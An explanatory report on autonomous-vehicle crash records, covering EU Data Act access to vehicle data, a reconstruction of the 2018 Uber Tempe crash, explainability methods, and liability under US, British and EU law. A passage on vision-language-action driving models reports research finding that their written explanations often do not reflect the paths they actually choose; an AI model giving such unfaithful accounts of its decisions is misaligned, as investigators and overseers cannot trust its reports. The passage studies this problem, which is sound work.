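The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to CMS's *Vehicle data in the era of the Data Act* (2025). It gives the user of a connected product, such as a car's owner or lessee, a right to data the product generates. The user can also have the data sent to someone they choose, such as an insurer or engineer. They don't have to sue anyone or show that the car was at fault.

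The right covers raw data and data that the manufacturer has processed only to make them usable, but not information "inferred or derived" from them. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains where this line falls in a car. Applied to the crash on the unlit road, it gives these results:

| Data | Within the owner's right? |
|---|---|
| Raw camera images and lidar points | Yes |
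| Radar signals before the software looks for objects | Yes |
| Speed, brake pressure, steering angle and location | Yes |
| Whether driver assistance was on | Yes |
| Detected objects and their labels | No |
| Predicted paths and risk assessments | No |
| Emergency braking data and assistance commands, beyond whether the feature was active | No |

The Commission reasons that a speed reading describes the vehicle itself, even if a computer calculated it. It considers an object label to be new information that the manufacturer created by investing in complex software, and the Act protects that investment. The guidance gives object detection that combines several sensors as an example, but its list of excluded data covers object detection and classification in general, so the exclusion would also apply to a car that relies on cameras alone.

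So the owner could obtain images in which the man in the dark coat is visible, but not the list that would show whether the software had detected him. An engineer could run her own detection software on the images. That might prove that a competent system could have detected him, but it would not show whether this one did. In the Key Largo case, the detections at 170 and 116 feet and the planned path would almost certainly count as derived data, which the Data Act would not have obliged Tesla to give to a European owner.

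Other data can fill some of the gaps indirectly. The right covers brake pressure and the driver's inputs, so if the pressure rose while her foot was off the pedal, the car probably braked by itself.

The owner can also demand only "readily available" data, meaning data that the data holder has or can lawfully get without disproportionate effort. Anything the car has sent to the manufacturer's server qualifies, which would include the raw images in an uploaded snapshot. Data that the car processes and deletes before anyone can access them do not qualify. Since a car discards most camera frames within seconds, the right to images probably matters mainly for footage saved because of a triggering event. Data still in a wrecked car are a harder case, because a manufacturer could argue that retrieving them from a damaged computer takes more than a simple operation.

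The Act requires the data holder to include the metadata needed to interpret the files and to supply the files at the same quality it has itself. If it provides access through the car's diagnostic port, it can't make the owner buy a special tool. An insurer that receives the data may have to pay the data holder reasonable compensation.

The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Data Act means. The guidance, including its exclusion of derived data, does not override other laws that require disclosure. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so an owner should check the current text before relying on any of this.

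An injured pedestrian has no right to the data under the Act, because she is not the car's user. She could ask the owner to request the data and pass them on, but an owner who had ignored a warning would have good reason to refuse. She would then have to rely on the police, or sue and use the disclosure rules in the EU's Product Liability Directive.

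## Reading the record and explaining what the vehicle did

A decoded crash file is only a long list of times, labels and numbers. To explain the crash, an investigator has to work out which entries were wrong and which of those errors affected what the vehicle did.

### From log to explanation

The investigator first aligns the clocks by looking for an event that appears in every file, such as the jolt of the impact, and shifting the timelines until that event falls at the same time in each.

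Next she replays the camera, lidar and radar data together, with the software's boxes, labels and predicted paths drawn over them. She then compares these outputs with what was really there, usually by marking the pedestrian's position by hand in each frame, preferably before she looks at the software's labels, which could sway her. Measurements taken at the scene provide a further check.

This comparison should reveal the first error, but that error may not have caused the crash. Software can mislabel a pedestrian and correct the label half a second later, while the car still has plenty of room to stop. To find out whether an error mattered, the investigator reruns the same software with one input changed. If the car brakes once she corrects the label, the mislabeling mattered, but if it still doesn't brake, a later step also went wrong.

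Her finding should separate what the record shows from what she inferred, and say what nobody has tested.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, spent 20 months on the case.

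NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software registered. The distances below, calculated from the recorded speeds, show how far the car still had to travel before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
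| 5.2 | 102 m | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
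| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The NTSB puts the car 350 feet (107 metres) away at the first detection and 243 feet (74 metres) away at 3.9 seconds, so the calculated distances could be wrong by about 3 metres.

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels mattered mainly because of a second fault. The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, even a short history would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without one, the software treated an unknown object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

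At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second. Uber had also programmed the software not to brake hard if the permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision altogether, so at 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

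Early accounts of the crash differ slightly from this one. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the sensors detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, and that the system first labelled her an unknown object and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical supporting document, is itself inconsistent, giving the first label as "vehicle" in its timeline and "other" in the text below it. The discrepancy makes little difference to the explanation here, but it would matter to anyone trying to blame the radar or the lidar for the first error.

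### When it became too late to stop

Police found in tests that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that stretch of road. At that rate, it would have stopped from 44 mph (71 km/h) in about 21 metres.

Uber's software could not brake that hard. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and could increase it by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. Stopping therefore took about 42 metres, and the software had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop in time. At that point it had been tracking Herzberg for more than 3 seconds and was predicting that she would continue along the next lane.

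By the time the car registered the emergency, 22 metres remained. If it had braked immediately within its own limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Braking at 0.92 g would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but the margin of about one metre is smaller than the uncertainty in the distance, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used it up. With the same braking and a more realistic delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph (31 km/h). Suppressing the brakes 1.2 seconds before impact almost certainly made the collision much faster, though the car may have hit her anyway.

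The operator had more time to react than the software used. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it, when roughly 18 metres remained. By then she couldn't have stopped the car even if she had reacted instantly. The car had left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

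That calculation seems to subtract the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time to impact. This is cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed. Based on the car's stopping distance, she had about 2.6 seconds after the bend to notice Herzberg and start braking.

### Which findings needed perception outputs

Investigators could have established a good deal about this crash without knowing what Uber's software had registered.

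| Finding | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The car was doing about 40 mph and did not brake hard before the impact | An ordinary crash recorder |
| A woman in a dark coat was pushing a bicycle across the car's path | Forward-facing video |
| The operator looked down for about 5 seconds | Cabin video |
| Her phone was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records |
| An attentive driver had time to stop | Speed, Herzberg's position and visibility tests at the scene |
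| The software detected Herzberg at 5.6 seconds and mislabelled her | Perception outputs |
| It lost her history and predicted the wrong path | Perception outputs and a description of the software's design |
| It withheld braking for a second | The planner's log and a description of the design |

The first five findings would have been enough to criticise the operator, but not to explain why the software failed. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward-facing footage only about 2 seconds before the impact, when the car is 38 metres away. Someone who had only that footage could easily have concluded that she appeared too late for the software to react.

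The road was much brighter than the footage suggests. Four days after the crash, police put an officer in similar dark clothing on the same road at the same time of night, and the officer driving the Volvo could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). The test shows that the camera was a poor guide to what a person could see, though it doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for somebody. The lidar, which supplies its own light, had detected Herzberg well before she appeared on video.

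The Volvo's factory-fitted recorders stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the NTSB found that this data matched Uber's log of the car's motion. It couldn't confirm Uber's object labels, because Volvo's collision-avoidance system was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The investigators relied on a data summary and a sensor playback from Uber for the labels. Uber had little reason to invent such embarrassing labels, but in a less clear-cut case an investigator would want the original files and a way to read them without the company's help.

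The operator told investigators that she had been interacting with Uber's tablet just before the crash, but a simple log from the tablet showed that she hadn't touched it for the previous 19 minutes.

### Rules and decision trees

Uber's software followed rules that engineers could describe, such as discarding an object's history when its label changed. Investigators could therefore explain much of what it did by applying those rules to the log. When the planner is a neural network, there may be no such rules. An analyst can instead fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to a large number of recorded moments. For example, the first question might be whether there was an object within 30 metres, and the second whether its predicted path crossed the car's. If both answers were yes, the tree would predict that the car would brake.

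The analyst needs the object lists, the predicted paths and the car's actions, but not the network itself, which makes the method attractive to outsiders. The result is easy to read, and the analyst can check it against the traffic rules.

A decision tree can match the car's behaviour closely and still be a bad explanation. If the car braked in 300 of 10,000 recorded moments, a tree that always predicts "no braking" would be right 97 per cent of the time but explain none of the braking. The analyst should test the tree on moments she didn't use to build it, and count how many of the braking events it predicts correctly.

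Even that shows only that the tree's predictions tend to match the car's actions. In Motional's test drive, a tree would have linked the cyclist to the braking, although the learned planner wasn't responding to the cyclist. A better test is to change an entry in the object list, feed the altered list to the real planner and check whether the car's action changes when the tree predicts it should. This requires access to the planner's software, and it works only if the planner uses the object list, which an end-to-end network may not.

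### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a camera image that highlights the areas with the most influence on a neural network's output, such as a braking command. One common method calculates how much that output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The analyst needs the image, the network's weights and usually the ability to trace calculations backwards through the network.

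A saliency map that highlights a pedestrian does not necessarily show that the network braked for her, though people tend to assume it does. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed why in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. A map that depended on that learning should have changed drastically. Maps based on simple gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, changed very little when the researchers randomized the upper layers. These maps still outlined the objects neatly, much as an edge-tracing program would.

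Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the network's weights but not that the highlighted area caused a particular decision. An analyst can test that more directly by hiding the area and rerunning the network. But if a grey rectangle is used to hide a pedestrian, the network's output may change because the rectangle is unusual in a road scene, not because the pedestrian is gone.

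In the Tempe crash, a saliency map over the camera images would probably not have explained the labels in the timeline, which came from radar and lidar. Herzberg was not visible in the forward camera's recording until about 2 seconds before the impact. Investigators who found the map convincing could have looked for a fault in the cameras instead.

### Counterfactual reruns

Rerunning the software with one thing changed requires more material than the other three methods. The analyst needs the recorded sensor data, the exact software version with its weights and settings, the map, and a computer that can run the software as the car did.

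An investigator should first rerun the crash with nothing changed. If the software doesn't reproduce the original labels and actions, rerunning it with a change proves little. She should also repeat each run, because small differences in timing can affect the result.

After the Tempe crash, Uber did a different kind of rerun. According to the NTSB, it fed the sensor data from the crash to a September 2018 version of its software. The new version correctly labelled Herzberg at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This suggests better software could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't identify the fault, because Uber had changed the tracking, path prediction, emergency braking and other parts of the software at once.

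Volvo simulated what its automatic emergency braking would have done if Uber's system hadn't disabled it. It tried 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these are best-case results.

To find out which fault mattered, somebody would have to rerun the software that was in the car with one change at a time. One rerun could keep the wrong labels but preserve her earlier positions whenever the label changed. Another could label her as a pedestrian throughout. The NTSB explains that the software could use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk, as long as the label stayed the same, so a stable label might have been enough. A third could leave the perception outputs unchanged and remove the one-second suppression of braking.

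Once the simulated car brakes in a replay, the recorded images no longer match its position. The analyst can establish when the software would have started braking, but needs a simulator to estimate what would have happened next. Herzberg might also have reacted differently to a car that was slowing down.

Edits to camera images also have to be convincing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from driving scenes and had software fill in the background. Five people rated samples from three editing tools for realism and leftover traces. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5 and also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights, because the network could have reacted to it.

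An analyst should also make an edit that ought not to matter, such as removing a litter bin about the size of the pedestrian from the pavement. If removing the bin changes the car's path as much as removing the pedestrian does, the network may be reacting only to the editing.

A careful finding on the Tempe crash would state as fact that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never labelled her as a pedestrian. It would call the discarded history a very likely reason for the wrong predictions, because the log and the description of the design agree. It would leave open whether keeping that history would have saved her. The NTSB also couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay.

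### Explanations in words

Some newer driving models can generate a text explanation of their driving. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates a short description of the scene and its planned action, and then produces a driving path. The text might state that the vehicle will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If the vehicle stores that text, an investigator can read it without special tools.

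The danger is that the text may be plausible but unrelated to the path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. Text can help a model drive better without being a true account of its decision.

Song and colleagues (2025) had already given reason for doubt by training driving models with and without written reasoning. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, planning could remain strong without the reasoning, or even without the images, but got worse when the researchers removed other information supplied as text. The results showed that the models could learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a trained model that writes reasoning uses it.

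To test that, Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four finished models and left the images unchanged. They might replace a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the path was clear, then have the model produce a new path. As a control, they reworded the original sentence without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that rewording. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved.

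In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 model, reversing the decision in the text moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than rewording it. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, about five times that difference. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more to the presence of text than to its content. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had on average 16 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had 3 per cent.

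A car isn't necessarily driving badly if inserting false text into its stated reason barely changes its path. If a pedestrian is plainly visible, the car shouldn't drive on because somebody has inserted the words "the path is clear". But when changing the stated reason has so little effect, an investigator can't treat that reason as the cause of what the car did.

The researchers also checked whether the models' paths matched their written output. For scenes where a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on.

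| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test may be a little unfair, because it uses only the end of the path, and a car that moves left around a parked lorry and then returns to its lane could end up on either side of where it started. Still, an investigator who had only the text from these models would be unwise to rely on it even for the car's planned direction.

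Agreement between text and action is not enough to show that the text caused the action. AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, yet changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Presumably the model derives both from the same images, so they agree even though one doesn't cause the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path was more sensitive to changes in meaning, but the direction stated in its text poorly predicted its path.

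When Manalu and colleagues removed an object that a model had cited and had the model write new text, the new text no longer mentioned the object. This suggests that the descriptions depend on what is in the images. But the model's new path didn't always follow the new text.

Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between written reasoning and driving paths when they compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes. Further training often made the paths more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a critic, a second model that rewards text for matching the scene and staying consistent from one step to the next. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4 per cent over an existing method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18 per cent over training for accurate paths alone.

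Those scores are hard to interpret because a model can learn to write more consistent explanations without using them. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their test on artificially altered scenes with rare hazards is more useful, because it at least examines what the model does when the scene changes. Their model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model in that test.

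An investigator should treat a stored explanation as a lead to test. If the text mentions a pedestrian, she can remove the pedestrian from the images and rerun the model. If it gives a reason for turning, she can change the reason and see whether the car still turns. Both tests require the model as well as the stored text.

### What no log can show

Uber's test car recorded far more than an ordinary car does, but investigators still couldn't determine how Herzberg had reached the middle of the road, or whether she had failed to notice the car or expected it to brake. The operator's phone was out of the cabin camera's view, so they relied on the streaming records. A car that kept only the 7 seconds of images specified in the UN rules would have covered the whole time the software was detecting Herzberg, but missed most of the 23 times the operator looked down in the last three minutes, which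 are the best evidence that her final glance wasn't a momentary lapse.

A log also can't show why a trained network produced a particular label. The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage it blames the lack of a crosswalk and a design that didn't allow for people crossing elsewhere. In another it says the software could identify such people but didn't treat them as intending to cross. The second account fits the description of the software better, but it doesn't explain the wrong label.

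If a network mislabels a person pushing a bicycle at night, the bicycle may have caused the error. Rerunning the network with the bicycle removed could show whether the label depended on it, but not why the network had learned to respond that way. What the network learned is spread over a vast number of weights, each shaped by many training examples. Adding 500 night-time recordings of people pushing bicycles might correct the label, but so might training for longer on the original recordings. If both worked, engineers could repair the fault but still couldn't report a single cause.

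If the software or its weights are missing, an investigator can still compare the recorded labels with the scene, but she can't make a saliency map that depends on the weights or rerun the crash with one thing changed. Running a later version of the software, as Uber did, shows only how that version would have handled the scene. Training a replacement on the same data may not help, because networks that start from different random weights can make different mistakes. The investigator could show that the car mislabelled a pedestrian, but not whether it would have recognized the pedestrian in a lighter coat.

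## Using the record to decide who is legally responsible

A court has to establish who or what was driving, whether someone breached a duty or the car was defective, whether that caused the harm, and who has the burden of proof. It can decide these questions without a complete explanation of the crash. For example, if the record shows that a network lost track of a pedestrian, the judge may not need to know why.

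In an invented crash, Owen's car has an ADS that lets him read while it drives, as long as he takes over when prompted. At dusk the car is travelling through a town at 50 km/h as Ines crosses the road. It brakes only for the last 10 metres and hits her at about 31 km/h. Her losses come to 200,000 in the local currency. She remembers nothing, Owen was looking at his magazine, and nobody else was there.

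The manufacturer suggests that Ines stepped out from behind a parked van when the car was 10 metres away. The perception record, if it is disclosed, will show no van. The software detected her at 60 metres, lost track of her at 45 and detected her again at 10.

### Which data answer which question

An activation log usually settles who or what was driving. Here it shows that the ADS had been on for eleven minutes and had issued no takeover request to Owen. A court also has to check the log against the legal meaning of "on". In Britain, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify how a feature is engaged and disengaged, and the locations and circumstances it covers. The log therefore needs to record location as well as time.

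To prove a breach of duty, Ines would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing software without testing it at dusk. To prove a defect, she would have to show that the car was less safe than the law requires, whether or not anybody was careless. The log can't establish whether the car drove badly. The late braking is hard to defend if she was in plain view from 60 metres, but no driver could have stopped if she stepped out at 10 metres. The speed and brake data are the same in both cases, so only the images and the object list can establish which happened.

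Causation depends on when the fault occurred. The car needed 16 metres to stop and lost track of Ines at 45 metres, so it would almost certainly have stopped in time if it had kept tracking her. If it had lost her at 12 metres instead, it would have hit her anyway, at about 25 km/h rather than 31. The defect would then have made her injuries worse without causing the collision. An investigator needs the distances in the perception record to distinguish these cases.

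The law, not the data, determines who has to prove all this, and that rule decides who loses when data are missing. In an ordinary American or British civil case, the claimant has to show that her version is more likely than not. If the two stories about the van look equally likely, she loses.

### The United States

Ines could sue for negligence or for a product defect. The tests vary from state to state, but she would normally have to prove that there was a fault or defect and that it caused her injuries.

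Some defects can be proved without perception data. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the two design-defect theories that the judge in Benavides v. Tesla allowed to go to trial. One was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and the other was that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. The car had shut Autopilot off for inattention 23 times in three months, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. The car's location, an activation log and a count of the shut-offs are enough to support both theories.

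Neither theory would help Ines, because Owen was using the system where and how the manufacturer intended. She has to show that something went wrong in the driving itself. She has a strong case if she gets the perception record, which she could demand in discovery. Some American courts let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, but usually only if the claimant can rule out other causes, and Ines can't rule out the van without the record.

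So the missing record counts against her, unless she can show that the manufacturer destroyed it to keep it from her. She could also sue Owen, but he would produce the activation log and argue that the car was driving itself. Whether that defense protects him depends on state law.

### Great Britain

Under British law, Ines can claim from the insurer without proving that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. Part 1, *Automated vehicles*, of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can't use the policy's terms to avoid paying her. A policy can exclude injuries caused by altered or outdated software, but only injuries to an insured person such as Owen.

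The insurer can argue that Ines was partly to blame and pay her less. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains that the ordinary rules on contributory negligence apply, and that the insurer may then claim against anyone else who was liable. But the insurer must normally prove that she was careless, and without the record it would have trouble showing that she stepped out from behind a van.

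The activation log also affects whether Owen can claim for his own injuries. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that the Department for Transport issued in December 2025, he can claim from the insurer like any other victim if the ADS was on. If it was off, he was the driver and an ordinary policy won't pay for his injuries. Even if the ADS was on, the insurer owes Owen nothing if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the car drive itself in unsuitable circumstances, according to *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (Johnson, 2023). Ines would still receive her money.

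The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals mainly with regulation and criminal law. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. Owen would be the "user-in-charge", the person who is in a position to control the vehicle but isn't controlling it. While the self-driving feature is engaged, he generally commits no offence because of how the car drives, though he remains responsible for things like unpaid tolls and his own fitness to drive.

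The 2024 Act allows the government to make giving data to insurers a condition of authorising vehicles and licensing operators, but does not itself impose that duty. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* reports that ministers are considering such a duty and a retention period of 39 months, which covers the three years people have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data. The Law Commissions, which review British law, proposed that insurers receive at least the time and place of each activation, takeover request and detected collision. From these, an insurer could work out that it had to pay Ines, but not whether it could recover the money from the manufacturer.

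Much of this system does not operate yet. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the Act came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). But in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects the regime for authorising self-driving vehicles only in the second half of 2027. Until it starts, nobody can be a user-in-charge, because the definition requires an authorised vehicle.

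Parliament also has to approve the safety principles that will describe good automated driving. Under the draft, vehicles should match a careful and competent human driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, note that officials may later use the principles to judge a vehicle's driving in a collision, although the draft doesn't expressly address data collection. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), a further consultation on the wider framework should follow around the turn of the year. In September 2026, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still listed insurers' access to data among the unsettled issues.

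### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. Ines would still have to prove the defect, her losses and the link between them. In many European countries, she would first claim from the car's insurer under national traffic law. The insurer could then take over her claim against the manufacturer under the directive.

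Under the directive, if Ines presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and can also protect trade secrets.

The directive also lets courts presume some of what Ines would otherwise have to prove. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it then has to produce evidence of its own.

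- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- The court does the same if Ines shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If there was a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If Ines faces excessive difficulties because the technology is complex, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, but only if she shows that they are likely.

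A manufacturer that refuses to hand over the recording will probably lose. The court would presume a defect, and being run over is a typical result of defective pedestrian detection. To rebut the presumption, the manufacturer would need good evidence that there was a van, and the best evidence is the recording it withheld.

Ines is in a much weaker position if the car never stored the recording. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that has no recording has arguably not breached it. "Obvious malfunction" doesn't help her much either, because the malfunction is obvious only if she was in plain view. If the law required a recorder and the car had none, the manufacturer could argue that the rule exists to preserve evidence, not to prevent collisions.

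She would then have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulties and show that a defect was likely. How much this helps her may depend on the country. A German judge ordinarily has to be fully convinced of a fact, so showing only a likelihood is significantly easier. An Irish court already decides civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so showing that a defect was likely may be little easier than meeting the ordinary standard. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" and questions whether the directive allows this. Courts have yet to settle these points.

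Two other provisions affect how useful a recording is. A product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later, so a rerun on newer software, like Uber's after the Tempe crash, would not prove a defect on its own. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Makers of learned driving software may well use this defence, but earlier recordings of the same network losing pedestrians at dusk would be powerful evidence against it. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany generally retains it.

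The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). If Ines sued a careless fleet operator instead of a manufacturer, she would have to rely on national law.

### Which cars and countries the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left a one-day gap that a correction closed in May 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so for years most European crashes will fall outside the new presumptions. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a substantial modification or update might bring an older product under the new law, which could matter for cars that receive new driving software every few months.

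Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its Act on 27 October. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claimants are affected by these delays because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until national law implements it.

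Germany went further than the directive on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. But if a supplier refuses, the court doesn't presume a defect, and the supplier may be entitled to withhold its trade secrets. This could hurt Ines if the company that wrote the perception software holds the only readable copy. The Act also lets an independent expert examine secret material, such as source code or training data, with access on the other side limited to its lawyers.

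The German chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK) objected to the disclosure rules. Its *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) argued that they contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and force companies to prepare costly documentation against fishing expeditions. The government's draft law, in Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), put the yearly cost of disclosure at only about €35,000 for the state courts and €26,000 for companies. The government presumably expected very few disclosure orders, and it made the estimate before parliament extended disclosure to third parties.

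### The same crash under three laws

The table assumes that the British system is fully in force, that the EU country has implemented the directive and that Owen's car is new enough for it to apply. In each case the activation log survives.

| Law | With the perception record | Without it | Who bears the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ines can prove the defect and causation | She can't refute the story about the van | Ines |
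| Great Britain | The insurer pays Ines and has a good claim against the manufacturer | The insurer probably still pays, but can't prove its own claim | The insurer, and its customers through their premiums |
| EU, manufacturer withholds the record | Ines can prove the defect and causation | The court presumes the defect and probably causation | The manufacturer |
| EU, car never stored the record | Does not arise | Ines has to show that a defect was likely | Mostly Ines, unless a motor insurer has already paid her |

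The presumptions in the last two rows give manufacturers a reason to record less, because a manufacturer can lose a case by refusing to share data it has recorded. Presumptions therefore work best alongside rules that set a minimum for what the car must store.

### Whether presumptions can replace the data

People outside the company may have less need for the perception data if a court can presume a defect or an insurer has to pay regardless. Under the British scheme, they largely don't need it for compensation, where it would mainly matter to an insurer that wanted to pay Ines less.

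This is much less true of recovering the money afterwards. Suppose a British insurer pays for 50 crashes like this one, at £200,000 each, and 30 of them were caused by defective software. With the records, it could recover up to £6 million from manufacturers. Without them, its customers would pay that sum through their premiums, and the manufacturers would have less reason to improve their software.

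The vehicle's operator may also be the one who owes the money. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical automated lorry that returns to its depot with road dirt on a sensor and leaves again at 5 a.m. unchecked. If the lorry then fails to detect another vehicle properly, the operator may be at fault for sending it out. The raw sensor data would show the dirt. An insurer that covers the operator may then have paid for its own customer's mistake and have nobody to recover the money from.

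A European manufacturer that loses because of a presumption has a similar problem with its suppliers. It can seek a contribution from any supplier that is also liable, but only under national law, and the presumption does not establish whether the camera or the perception software failed.

Criminal courts need more precise evidence. Prosecutors can't rely on a civil presumption to convict an engineer or a company director, because they normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. British law partly reverses this burden for the user-in-charge. To claim immunity, Owen has to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for responding to any takeover request had not run out, so a missing activation log counts against him.

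An imprecise log could also hurt the driver. Suppose the car asked him to take over within a ten-second transition period, and the collision came between 9.5 and 10.5 seconds after the request. A recorder accurate only to one second couldn't show whether he was still immune.

Perception data would become relevant if Owen had taken over just before the crash. He would keep his immunity for the consequences of something the car had done earlier, unless they were also due to his driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A court would have to know what was in front of him when he took the wheel, and how much time he had.

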